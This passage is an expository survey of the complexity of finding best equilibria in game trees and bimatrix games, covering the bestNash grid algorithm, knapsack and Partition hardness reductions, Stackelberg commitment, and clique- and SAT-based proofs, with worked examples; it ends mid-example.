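Backward induction with fixed choices finds only the points (1, 3) and (3, 3) of the last set. According to Littman and colleagues, a learning algorithm that Huang and Sycara developed for such games in 2003 has the same limitation, because it builds on anyNash.

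Randomising can't help in this way in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria give the same payoffs. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*, prove a related result for a broad class of two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, including games with chance moves and infinitely many stages. Replacing each randomised choice in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with any one of the actions it uses still gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. They also construct a three-player game that isn't zero-sum, in which the first player gets at most 1 in any pure subgame-perfect equilibrium but 1.5 when all three players randomise evenly.

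### Keeping the sets small

Most of these sets contain infinitely many payoff pairs, so the algorithm needs a finite description of them, and that description must not become much longer at every step up the tree. Littman and colleagues solve both problems with a grid.

Let n₁ be the number of different payoffs that Player 1 gets at the leaves, and n₂ the number for Player 2. On a graph with Player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and Player 2's on the vertical axis, vertical lines at the n₁ values and horizontal lines at the n₂ values form (2n₁ − 1)(2n₂ − 1) pieces: grid points, segments between neighbouring points, and rectangles between neighbouring lines. Every set U(i) is a union of some of these pieces, so the algorithm can store it as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each piece.

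For the small tree, Player 1's possible payoffs are 2 and 1000, and Player 2's are 3, 4 and 100. This gives 3 × 5 = 15 pieces: six points, seven segments and two rectangles. The set at Player 1's node consists of the vertical segments from (2, 3) to (2, 4) and from (2, 4) to (2, 100), including their endpoints. At the root, the algorithm discards the lower segment and adds the horizontal one from (2, 4) to (1000, 4).

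The proof that every set fits the grid is by induction, from the leaves up. The payoff pair at a leaf is a grid point. When a player chooses one child for certain, the algorithm removes the pairs that give this player less than the smallest payoff available at the other child. Every piece begins and ends on grid lines, so that smallest payoff is a grid value. The cut therefore runs along a grid line and doesn't split any piece.

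Suppose instead that Player 1 randomises. The algorithm can only mix pairs that give Player 1 the same payoff, which lie on the same vertical line. If both children have pairs on that line, mixing fills in everything between the lowest and the highest of them. These two heights are grid values and stay the same as the line moves between two neighbouring grid lines, so the mixtures fill entire rectangles. For example, if one child has the set [2, 1000] × {3} and the other has [2, 1000] × {4}, Player 1 can produce every pair in the rectangle [2, 1000] × [3, 4]. The same argument works for Player 2 with the axes exchanged. It depends on having only two players, because fixing one player's payoff then leaves only the other's to vary.

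Comparing every piece of one set with every piece of the other would take on the order of (n₁n₂)² steps. The algorithm avoids this by going through the grid one column at a time for Player 1, or one row at a time for Player 2. In each column or row it finds the lowest and highest marked entries and marks everything between them. This takes on the order of n₁n₂ steps. With n nodes there are at most n merges, so the total running time is

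O(n · n₁ · n₂).

Neither n₁ nor n₂ can exceed the number of leaves, so the running time grows at most with the cube of the tree's size. It is much shorter if the leaves have only a few different payoffs, as they do in many games with points or prizes.

Once the algorithm has the set at the root, it only needs to check the upper-right corner of each piece to find the best pair, because none of the four objectives gets worse when a player's payoff rises. These corners are grid points, so some best equilibrium always gives each player an expected payoff equal to a number that appears at some leaf, even when the equilibrium requires randomising.

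### An experiment with a card game

To find out how often this matters, Littman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a two-player version of the card game Oh Hell. Each player declares a contract, the number of rounds they will win. A player who wins exactly that many rounds gets 10 points plus the number in the contract, and otherwise loses the same amount. The second player to declare may not make the contracts add up to the number of rounds, so at least one player always misses.

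The experiment used an open-handed version of the game, in which the players see each other's cards instead of hiding them, so the tree has no hidden information. It has no chance nodes either, because the deal and the choice of trump suit take place before the tree begins. The researchers ran both anyNash and bestNash on each of 1,000 random hands, with four cards per player and with five. The last five rows show how often bestNash found a better equilibrium than anyNash.

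| | 4 cards each | 5 cards each |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tree | about 10,000 | about 400,000 |
| Different payoffs per player | 6 | 7 |
| Running time of anyNash | 0.137 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Running time of bestNash | 0.605 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Hands with several equilibria | 30% | 52% |
| Better social optimum | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| Better for the "fairest" objective | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Better single maximum | 21.6% | 39.2% |
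| Better for Player 1 | 20.8% | 37.6% |
| Better for Player 2 | 9.4% | 17.1% |

The "fairest" equilibrium rarely improved, perhaps because at least one player misses the contract at every leaf. The worse-off player therefore loses at least 10 points, so the smaller payoff has little room to vary.

The running times are far below the cubic worst case. With five cards, n · n₁ · n₂ is about 20 million, while n³ is more than 10¹⁶. bestNash took four to six times as long as anyNash.

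The researchers also ran a simpler algorithm that finds the best equilibrium without randomising. It was about twice as fast as bestNash and half as fast as anyNash. For the social optimum, its result was worse than that of bestNash in 7.6% of the four-card hands and 11.8% of the five-card hands. So bestNash had to randomise in about a third of the four-card hands where it improved the total, and in somewhat more than a quarter of such five-card hands. For the other objectives, the simpler algorithm did as well as bestNash on every hand. Randomising can help with those objectives in other games, such as the tree with four decisions, where it raises Player 1's best payoff from 3 to 5.

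These percentages measure how often the equilibrium improved, not by how much. They also depend on the game. Oh Hell has few distinct payoffs, so ties are common. If the payoffs were drawn from a continuous range, ties would almost never occur, and anyNash would nearly always find the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Empty threats and the best plain Nash equilibrium

All the equilibria that bestNash considers are subgame perfect. Nash equilibria in general also include those that rely on empty threats, so the best Nash equilibrium is at least as good as the best subgame perfect one by any of the objectives, and can be much better.

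Suppose Player 1 can end the game at (1, 5) or let Player 2 choose between (3, 1) and (0, 0). In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 2 would choose (3, 1) because 1 is better than 0, so Player 1 lets Player 2 choose and gets 3 instead of 1. The total is 4. In another Nash equilibrium, Player 2 would choose (0, 0), so Player 1 ends the game at (1, 5), for a total of 6. Player 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by deviating, and Player 2 can't gain by changing a choice that play never reaches.

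Replacing the 5 with a million would raise the second equilibrium's total to 1,000,001 and leave the first at 4. Whether it makes sense to aim for the larger total depends on whether Player 2 can commit to the threat. If Player 1 doesn't believe the threat and lets Player 2 choose, carrying it out lowers Player 2's payoff by 1.

*∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Sølvsten, 2020) describes the algorithm of Littman and colleagues as computing the set of Nash payoffs in deterministic two-player trees. That description is too broad if it refers to plain Nash equilibria. In the example just given, bestNash computes a set containing only (3, 1), although (1, 5) is also a Nash payoff.

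Finding the best plain Nash equilibrium is easier. The algorithm first computes how severely the players can punish each other. Let m₁(v) be the lowest payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1 if play starts at node v. At a leaf, this is Player 1's payoff. At one of Player 1's nodes it is the largest m₁ among the children, and at one of Player 2's nodes it is the smallest. Let m₂(v) be the corresponding payoff for Player 2, with the roles exchanged. Backward induction computes both in linear time.

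A single path leads from the root to each leaf, whose payoffs we write as (p₁, p₂). If Player 1 leaves this path by moving to another child c, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to m₁(c), so Player 2 can make the deviation unprofitable if and only if m₁(c) ≤ p₁. The leaf is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if this inequality holds for every move by which Player 1 could leave the path, and the corresponding inequality holds for every such move by Player 2.

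In the example, Player 2's node has m₁ = 0, because Player 2 can choose (0, 0). This is less than 1, so (1, 5) is an equilibrium outcome. The leaf (3, 1) also passes the test, but (0, 0) doesn't, because Player 1 could get 1 by ending the game.

A single pass down the tree can test all the leaves if it keeps track of the largest m₁ and m₂ among the alternatives along the current path. *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, proves that this kind of method takes linear time to list all pure Nash outcomes of a two-player tree without chance nodes. The theorem also covers trees with hidden information if the players have perfect recall.

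The theorem only covers pure equilibria, but with perfect information randomising can't improve on them. To see why, we can follow any Nash equilibrium down from the root. Where a player randomises, all the options in use are equally good for that player, so we follow the one that is best for the other player. Neither player's expected payoff falls at any step, so the path ends at a leaf that gives both players at least as much as the original equilibrium did. That leaf also passes the test, because any departure from the path that guaranteed a player more than the leaf does would have been a profitable deviation in the original equilibrium. For all four objectives, the best plain Nash equilibrium is therefore among the pure ones, and an algorithm can find it in linear time.

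The tree with four decisions shows why subgame-perfect equilibria differ from plain Nash equilibria. A plain Nash equilibrium can reach (5, 2) without randomising. In it, Player 1 would continue at decision 2 and choose (3, 1) at decision 4, and Player 2 would stop at decision 3. Player 2 can then get only 2 by continuing at decision 1, and so is willing to stop there. But Player 1's plan for decision 2 is an empty threat, since continuing there gives Player 1 0 and stopping gives 1. The fair coin at decision 4 limits Player 2 to the same payoff of 2 without requiring Player 1 to act against Player 1's own interests.

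## What chance moves and a third player change

The bestNash algorithm is fast because every set of equilibrium payoffs fits a fixed grid, drawn through the payoffs at the leaves. Chance nodes break this. A player mixes two options only if both are equally good for that player, but a chance node averages whatever lies below it. If S and T are the payoff sets of its two children, and the first has probability p, the chance node's own set is

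{ps + (1 − p)t : s ∈ S, t ∈ T}.

### How averaging multiplies the possibilities

Hansen and Sølvsten use a small subtree in which two players can give each other an item worth a. Player 1 either gives the item to Player 2, for payoffs (0, a), or passes. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 either gives the item to Player 1, for (a, 0), or discards it, for (0, 0). Player 2 gets 0 either way, so any choice is optimal. Player 1 passes if Player 2 would give the item with positive probability, and is indifferent if Player 2 would always discard it. The equilibrium payoffs therefore form an L with its corner at (0, 0) and its tips at (a, 0) and (0, a).

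Suppose a chance node leads to one of three such subtrees with equal probability, and the items are worth 1, 2 and 4. If each item goes to one player for certain, Player 1 expects k/3 and Player 2 expects (7 − k)/3, where k is the total value of Player 1's items and can be any whole number from 0 to 7. None of these eight outcomes is better for both players than another, so the algorithm can't discard any of them. None is a grid point either, because the grid lines are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Adding an item worth twice as much as the last doubles the number of outcomes. With 40 items, the tree has only 201 nodes but more than 10¹² such outcomes.

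bestNash fails here because it lists the outcomes, but a better algorithm might not need to. Hansen and Sølvsten's proof of hardness uses the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For n items with a total value of K, both players can expect K/(2n) if and only if such a split exists. Partition is NP-complete, so finding the "fairest" equilibrium is NP-hard. The highest total is easy to find in this tree, since it only requires that nobody discards anything. Littman and colleagues used a different construction for that objective.

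### The knapsack reduction

In the knapsack problem, each of n objects has a weight wᵢ and a value vᵢ. The task is to choose objects with the highest total value whose total weight is at most a capacity c. Littman and colleagues turn this into a two-player game:

1. Player 1 starts or aborts the game. Aborting gives Player 1 a payoff of −c/(nM), where M is a large constant.
2. If Player 1 starts, a chance node picks one of the n objects with equal probability.
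3. Player 2 quits, for payoffs (0, 0), or passes to Player 1.
4. Player 1 packs the object, for payoffs (−wᵢ/M, vᵢ), or leaves it out, for (−wᵢ/M, 0).

Player 1 is indifferent at the last step because the loss of wᵢ/M from passing has already happened. If Player 1 would pack the object, Player 2 passes and gets vᵢ. If Player 1 would leave it out, Player 2 gets 0 from either move and can quit. Each object therefore contributes either its full weight and value or nothing.

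At the root, Player 1's expected payoff from starting is −W/(nM), where W is the total weight of the packed objects. Starting is at least as good as aborting if and only if W ≤ c, so the choice at the root enforces the capacity.

Littman and colleagues' printed sketch gives Player 2 "a very large sum" if Player 1 aborts, but this doesn't work. If the objects don't all fit together (if they do, the knapsack problem is trivial), Player 1 could plan to pack everything. Aborting would then be optimal for Player 1, and the total payoff would be enormous whatever the best knapsack is worth. Giving Player 2 a payoff of 0 when Player 1 aborts fixes this. Player 2 has no influence on whether Player 1 aborts, so the fix changes how the equilibria rank without changing any player's incentives.

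For example, suppose objects A, B and C have weights 3, 4 and 5 and values 4, 5 and 6, and the capacity is 7. With M = 100, aborting gives Player 1 a payoff of −7/300, or about −0.023.

| Objects Player 1 would pack | Weight | Value | Player 1's payoff from starting | Move at the root | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | start | 0 |
| A | 3 | 4 | −0.010 | start | 1.323 |
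| B | 4 | 5 | −0.013 | start | 1.653 |
| C | 5 | 6 | −0.017 | start | 1.983 |
| A and B | 7 | 9 | −0.023 | start | 2.977 |
| A and C | 8 | 10 | −0.027 | abort | −0.023 |
| B and C | 9 | 11 | −0.030 | abort | −0.023 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 15 | −0.040 | abort | −0.023 |

The best equilibrium packs A and B, which is also the best knapsack. Player 1 is then indifferent between starting and aborting. Multiplying the total by n gives 8.93, and rounding up gives the knapsack's value of 9. Rounding up always gives the right value if weights and values are whole numbers and M is larger than c, because the weights then reduce the total by less than one unit of value.

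Randomising doesn't help. If Player 2 passes an object that Player 1 would pack only some of the time, always packing it would raise its value with no extra loss. If Player 2 sometimes passes an object that Player 1 would never pack, quitting instead would avoid the loss. Both changes raise the total without making Player 1 less willing to start. Aborting some of the time only lowers the total. A polynomial-time algorithm for the best equilibrium would therefore solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time.

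The same tree shows that two other objectives are hard. Player 1 never gets more than 0, and Player 2's highest equilibrium payoff is the best knapsack value divided by n, so finding the best equilibrium for Player 2, or the one with the highest single payoff, also solves the knapsack problem.

With chance nodes, allowing empty threats no longer makes the problem easier. Once Player 1 starts, every object comes up with positive probability, so a suboptimal move by Player 2 at any of them would lower Player 2's expected payoff. According to Hansen and Sølvsten, the threshold problem for two-player trees with chance nodes is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

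### Hard only when the numbers are large?

The knapsack problem has a well-known algorithm that is fast when the capacity is small. It considers the objects one at a time and records the best value for every capacity up to c. For the example, the table looks like this:

| Objects considered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
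| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Each entry is either the entry above it or the new object's value plus the best value for the remaining capacity in the row above, whichever is larger. Filling the table takes about n · c steps. But the input contains only the digits of c, so a capacity of 10³⁰ adds just 31 digits to the input but requires more than 10³⁰ columns in the table.

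*Elements of Scheduling* (2020) calls such problems weakly NP-complete. They are NP-complete when the numbers in the input are in binary, but can be solved in polynomial time when they are in unary, where 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. A strongly NP-complete problem stays NP-complete even in unary.

Trees with chance nodes have a similar algorithm, because averaging axis-parallel rectangles gives another axis-parallel rectangle. Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers, and let D be a common multiple of the products of the chance probabilities' denominators along each path. Every payoff set then fits a uniform grid with spacing 1/D. At a chance node, the algorithm can add the children one at a time and merge outcomes that land on the same piece of the grid, as in the knapsack table. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the largest payoff and D. With a single chance node that has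 n equally likely branches, D is n.

But D can be huge even when every number is small. The fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on through 1/71 have the first 20 primes as denominators, and their smallest common denominator is about 5.6 × 10²⁶. *On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* (Wojtczak, 2018) studies knapsack and Partition with fractions and shows that this version of Partition is strongly NP-complete. Hansen and Sølvsten use that result to show that the threshold problem for two-player trees with chance nodes is also strongly NP-complete if payoffs can be fractions and each player has a required minimum payoff. The only exception is the version with whole numbers and a small D.

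Allowing only a few different payoffs, which speeds up bestNash, doesn't help either, because chance nodes can produce the missing payoffs as averages. For example, a leaf with payoffs (0, 4) is equivalent to a chance node that leads to (0, 6) with probability 2/3 and to (0, 0) otherwise. Hansen and Sølvsten use this to rescale any such game and convert it into one whose leaves contain only the payoffs −1, 0 and 1.

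### Committing to a strategy instead

A related problem has the same boundary between easy and hard but is easier to approximate. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and announces it, and the other, the follower, chooses a best reply. For example, airport police are the leader when they schedule patrols that an attacker can observe. The leader's strategy doesn't have to be a best reply to the follower's, so the leader can often do better than in any Nash equilibrium.

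*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) combines new results with earlier ones by Letchford and Conitzer. For two-player trees with perfect information, the table compares these results with those for Nash equilibria. In the table, s is the number of decision points and z is the number of leaves.

| What to find | Without chance nodes | With chance nodes |
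|---|---|---|
| Best subgame-perfect equilibrium | on the order of n · n₁ · n₂ steps | NP-hard |
| Leader's best commitment | on the order of s · z² steps | NP-hard, but easy to approximate |
| Leader's best commitment with signals | on the order of s · z steps | on the order of s · z steps |

In the last row, the leader can also send the follower random signals during play and commit to acting on them. In one of Bošanský and colleagues' examples, the leader can steer play to (2, 1) or (1, 3), where the first number is the leader's payoff, but the follower can leave at the start and get 2. Without signals, only (1, 3) keeps the follower in the game. If a fair random signal picks between the two outcomes, the follower expects 2 and stays, and the leader expects 1.5 instead of 1.

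Signals also fill the gaps in the payoff sets, turning them into convex polygons. When a chance node averages two convex polygons, the result has at most as many corners as the two combined, so the number of corners adds up instead of multiplying. The equilibrium problem is hard because it involves averaging sets that aren't convex, such as the L-shaped ones.

Without signals, Bošanský and colleagues can get within any chosen ε of the leader's best payoff. For each node, their algorithm makes a table that pairs each rounded payoff for the leader with the highest payoff the leader can offer the follower at the same time. Each level of the tree adds an error of at most one rounding step, so a small enough step keeps the total error below ε. The running time is proportional to the size of the tree times the cube of UH/ε, where U is the range of the leader's payoffs and H is the tree's height.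 The algorithm never rounds the follower's payoffs, because even a tiny error could change which move the follower prefers.

In an equilibrium both players have to prefer their moves, so neither player's payoffs are safe to round. No comparable scheme can exist for the best exact equilibrium unless P = NP. To show this, we can let the players stop before the chance node, a device that Hansen and Sølvsten use for another purpose. In the game with three items, Player 1 can first stop with payoffs (1, −100). If Player 1 continues, Player 2 can stop with payoffs (−100, 1). If both continue, the chance node picks an item.

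If the items are worth 1, 2 and 3, one player can get the 3 and the other the 1 and the 2. Both then expect 1, neither gains by stopping, and the total is 2. If the items are worth 1, 1 and 4, no equal split exists, so at least one player expects less than 1. If Player 2 does, Player 2 would stop, so Player 1 stops first to avoid losing 100. If only Player 1 does, Player 1 stops anyway. In both cases, the best total is −99.

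The same construction works for any list of items, with stopping payoffs of K/(2n), and replacing the 100 with a larger number makes the gap as large as we like. Even a very rough estimate of the best total would therefore solve Partition. The knapsack reduction alone doesn't rule out such estimates, because the knapsack problem is easy to approximate.

### Three or more players without chance

Littman and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for deterministic trees with three or more players. Their grid doesn't extend to these trees, because an indifferent player's choice can then change two other players' payoffs at once. If Player 1 chooses between (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the mixtures form a slanted line on which the payoffs of Players 2 and 3 add up to 1.

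Combining slanted lines can produce curved surfaces. Suppose Player 2 moves first and chooses which of two decisions Player 1 will face:

| Player 2's move | Player 1's options |
|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0) |
| Right | (0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1) |

Player 1 is indifferent in both cases. If Player 1 would choose the second option with the same probability y on each side, Player 2 gets y either way and can go left with any probability x. Player 1 then expects x, Player 2 expects y, and Player 3 expects

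x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y = x + y − 2xy.

The product xy makes this surface curved, so no collection of boxes can represent it exactly. The tree has seven nodes, and Player 3 doesn't move at any of them. But if this tree is part of a larger one, a decision by Player 3 further up can cut the surface along a curve.

This shows only that the old method fails. Hansen and Sølvsten proved in 2020 that the problem is strongly NP-hard for deterministic trees with five players. They adapted a construction by Ummels and Wojtczak in which three players imitate a chance node. To imitate a fair coin, Player A chooses heads or tails and gets 1 either way. Player B gets 1 only on heads, and Player C gets 1 only on tails. Before A chooses, B and then C can each stop the game and take 1/2, leaving the other two with 0. B would stop if A chose heads less than half the time, and C would stop if A chose heads more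 than half the time. So A gets the full payoff of 1 only in equilibria where A chooses heads exactly half the time.

Other stopping payoffs produce other probabilities, and a chain of such choices can imitate a chance node with many branches. The players who make these choices and the two who share the items in the Partition game add up to five. The theorem is about whether each player can get at least a given payoff, but adding options to stop early, as in the two-player example, extends it to the highest total payoff.

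The cases of three and four players appear to be open. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, showed that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in three-player trees without chance nodes, using a proof in which players also imitate chance. This makes it plausible that the best equilibrium is also hard to find with three players. It doesn't prove it, because a leader can commit to moves that would not be optimal in an equilibrium.

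With more players, the problem could be harder than NP-complete problems. Hansen and Sølvsten say that nobody has shown it to be in NP when players can randomise. They determine its exact complexity for a more general kind of game, in which different paths can lead to the same node and players must act the same way there whichever path play took. For these games the problem is ∃R-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Seven players are enough for this result with chance nodes, and thirteen without them.

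## Why the best equilibrium of a matrix game is NP-hard to find

A bimatrix game has only two players, who each move once, and no chance nodes. But Player 2 moves without knowing Player 1's choice, and this small amount of hidden information is enough to make the best equilibrium NP-hard to find.

### From cliques to equilibria

Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff. They did this by reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that all connect to one another.

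In the game they construct, each player has 2n strategies, because for every point i the player can either pick i or guess i. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Player 2 picks j | Player 2 guesses j |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks i | 1 + ε each if i = j; 1 each if i and j are connected; otherwise 0 each | if i = j, −M for Player 1 and k for Player 2; otherwise 0 each |
| Player 1 guesses i | if i = j, k for Player 1 and −M for Player 2; otherwise 0 each | 0 each |

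The constants are ε = 1/(nk) and M = nk², and the target for each player is 1 + ε/k. If the network has a clique of k points, both players can pick each of these points with probability 1/k. With probability 1/k they pick the same point and each get 1 + ε. Otherwise they pick two connected points and each get 1. Each player's average payoff is therefore 1 + ε/k, which meets the target.

Consider three points in a row, where 1 is connected to 2 and 2 to 3, and let k = 2. Then ε = 1/6, M = 12 and the target is 13/12. If Player 2 picks points 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, Player 1's strategies pay:

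| Player 1's strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pick 1 or pick 2 | 1/2 × 7/6 + 1/2 × 1 = 13/12 |
| Pick 3 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Guess 1 or guess 2 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Guess 3 | 0 |

If both players mix points 1 and 2, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

The guesses stop the players from being predictable. Without them, both players could pick point 2 every time and get 7/6, which is more than the target, and they could do the same in any network. With the guesses, this isn't an equilibrium, because a player who guesses point 2 gets 2. The payoff from a guess is k times the probability that the opponent picks that point, so it is only 1 against an opponent who mixes k points evenly.

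It remains to show that only a clique can produce a good enough equilibrium. Suppose that an equilibrium gives each player at least 1 + ε/k. Every strategy a player uses in it must then pay that player at least 1 + ε/k. The proof makes three claims:

1. **The players hardly ever guess.** If Player 1 sometimes guesses i, that guess must pay off, so Player 2 must sometimes pick i. Picking i pays Player 2 at most 1 + ε, minus M times the probability that Player 1 guesses i. For this to reach the target, the probability must be below ε/M, which equals 1/(nkM). All n guesses together have a probability below 1/(kM).
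2. **Each player picks at least k different points.** If Player 2 picked fewer, some point would have a probability of at least (1 − 1/(kM))/(k − 1). Guessing that point would pay Player 1 more than 1 + ε, the most that picking can ever pay. Player 1 would then do nothing but guess, which contradicts the first claim.
3. **If one player ever picks i, the other picks it with probability at least 1/k.** Picking i pays more than 1 only if the opponent also picks i. If the opponent does so with probability q, picking i pays at most 1 + εq, and this reaches the target only if q ≥ 1/k.

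Both players therefore pick the same points. They pick at least k points, each with probability at least 1/k, so they must pick exactly k, each with probability exactly 1/k, and never guess. Picking a point can give a payoff of 1 + ε/k only if that point is connected to all the others, so the k points form a clique.

With k = 3, the network of three points has no clique of size k, and the target is 28/27. If both players mixed all three points evenly, picking point 2 would give a payoff of 28/27, but picking 1 or 3 would give 19/27, so the players would stop picking 1 and 3. The game still has equilibria, by Nash's theorem. For example, any pair of guesses is an equilibrium with payoffs of 0.

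Unlike the knapsack problem, this problem remains NP-hard even when all the numbers in it are small. Multiplying all the payoffs by nk turns them into whole numbers of size at most n²k³.

### A shorter proof with an imitating player

*Simple complexity from imitation games* (McLennan and Tourky, 2010) gives simpler proofs of stronger versions of these results. It uses imitation games, in which both players choose from the same strategies and Player 2 wants to match Player 1's choice. One such game gives a very short reduction from the clique problem. Both players pick a point in a network. Player 1 gets 1 if the two points are connected, and Player 2 gets 1 if they are the same point. All other payoffs are 0.

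Let y be Player 2's mixed strategy in an equilibrium. Player 2 uses only points that Player 1 is most likely to pick, and Player 1 picks only best replies to y. So every point Player 2 uses is a best reply to y. Player 1's payoff is therefore the probability that two independent draws from y are connected.

Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus showed in 1965 how large this probability can be. If y uses two points that aren't connected, moving probability from one to the other changes the result linearly, so at least one of the two directions never lowers it. Moving all the probability in that direction removes a point from y. Repeating this leaves a clique of s points. Two draws from a clique are connected unless they are the same point, which happens with probability at least 1/s. So if the largest clique has ω points, Player 1 can't get more than 1 − 1/ω.

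Player 1 gets exactly that if both players mix evenly over the points of a largest clique. This is an equilibrium, because a point outside the clique is connected to at most ω − 1 of the clique's points and so gives no higher payoff than a point inside it. Finding the best equilibrium for Player 1 therefore gives the size of the largest clique, even though every payoff in the game is 0 or 1. The proof extends to finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff if we multiply Player 1's payoffs by n². This doesn't change the equilibria, but it makes the total depend so heavily on Player 1's payoff that we can also work out ω from the highest total.

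### Six questions about equilibria

Gilboa and Zemel asked six questions about Nash equilibria, and the same six about correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The table gives their results for two players.

| Is there ... | Nash equilibria | Correlated equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| an equilibrium that gives each player at least r? | NP-complete | polynomial time |
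| exactly one equilibrium? | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| an equilibrium that uses only strategies from a given list? | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| an equilibrium that uses every strategy on a given list? | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| an equilibrium in which each player uses at least r strategies? | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k strategies? | NP-complete, even in zero-sum games | NP-complete, even in zero-sum games |

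Uniqueness is coNP-complete rather than NP-complete because it is the answer "no" that has a short proof, namely two different equilibria.

A small change to the clique game proves several of these results at once. Each player gets an extra strategy, O, which always gives that player the target payoff. If only one player chooses O, the other gets −M. Both players choosing O is always an equilibrium. Any player who would otherwise get less than the target switches to O, and this eliminates the equilibria in which both players guess. For k of at least 2, a second equilibrium exists if and only if the network has a clique of k points. The same condition determines whether some equilibrium avoids O, and whether each player uses at least two strategies in some equilibrium.

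The problem in the last row of the table is unusual because it is hard even in zero-sum games, where linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly and all equilibria have the same payoffs. The proof uses the set cover problem. Suppose Ann can work shifts 1 and 2, Ben shifts 3 and 4, and Cat shifts 2 and 3. Can k of them cover all four shifts? In the corresponding game, Player 1 picks a worker and Player 2 picks a shift or passes. The table below shows what Player 2 pays Player 1 when k = 2.

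| | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ann and Ben can together cover everything, so if Player 1 picks each of them half the time, Player 1 gets at least 1/2 on average whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 always loses exactly 1/k by passing, which is 1/2 here because k = 2. Player 1 picking Ann and Ben equally often and Player 2 passing is therefore an equilibrium, in which Player 1 uses two strategies and Player 2 uses one.

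Conversely, the workers that Player 1 uses in an equilibrium must cover every shift. Otherwise Player 2 could choose an uncovered shift and pay nothing, although Player 1 can guarantee a positive payoff by picking all the workers equally often. So an equilibrium with at most k strategies per player gives a team of at most k workers. (Gilboa and Zemel's game also has a row that pays Player 1 a small fixed amount, but no equilibrium uses it.)

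If k is very small, an algorithm can try every combination of up to k strategies for each player. This takes on the order of n^(ck) steps for some constant c, where n is now the number of strategies per player. With 1,000 strategies each, there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose two strategies for each player and 2.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose three. No method is likely to avoid this growth. *Parameterized Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* (Hermelin, Huang and colleagues, 2010) derives from earlier work that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

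If FPT and W[1] are different, no algorithm can find cliques of k points in time F(k) · nᶜ with an exponent c that doesn't depend on k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the two classes are different, but refuting it doesn't show that they are equal. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, therefore uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many lower bounds that used to depend on the hypothesis.

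Hermelin and colleagues also found an exception for games where every row and column of both matrices has at most ℓ non-zero entries. For any fixed k and ℓ, the time is polynomial in n, with an exponent that doesn't depend on either. Their algorithm builds a network that connects a row and a column if the cell where they meet contains a non-zero payoff. It looks for an equilibrium whose set of strategies doesn't contain that of a smaller equilibrium. These strategies and their neighbours form at most two connected pieces of the network. Since each row or column has few neighbours, there are far fewer such pieces than combinations of strategies.

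### From logical formulas to equilibria

In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm used a single reduction to prove most of Gilboa and Zemel's results and several new ones. In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008), they revised the payoffs to show that the best equilibrium is also hard to approximate. The payoffs below are from the 2008 paper.

The reduction starts from the satisfiability problem. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or "not x₁", and a clause is a set of literals. A formula is satisfiable if there is a way to make each variable true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. For a formula with n variables, both players have the same strategies: one for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and a fallback strategy f. The game is symmetric, so it is enough to give Player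 1's payoffs:

| Player 1 plays | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a literal | n − 1, but n − 4 against its negation | n − 4 | 0 |
| a variable | n, but 0 against either of its own literals | n − 4 | 0 |
| a clause | n, but 0 against a literal it contains | n − 4 | 0 |
| f | n − 1 | n − 1 | ε |

Here ε is a small positive number. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the formula has two clauses, "x₁ or not x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂", and is true when both variables are true or both are false. Suppose Player 2 plays the literals x₁ and x₂ with probability 1/2 each. Since n = 2, Player 1's expected payoffs are:

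| Player 1 plays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| the literal x₁ or x₂ | 1 |
| the literal "not x₁" or "not x₂" | 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × 1 = −1/2 |
| either variable | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| either clause | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| f | 1 |

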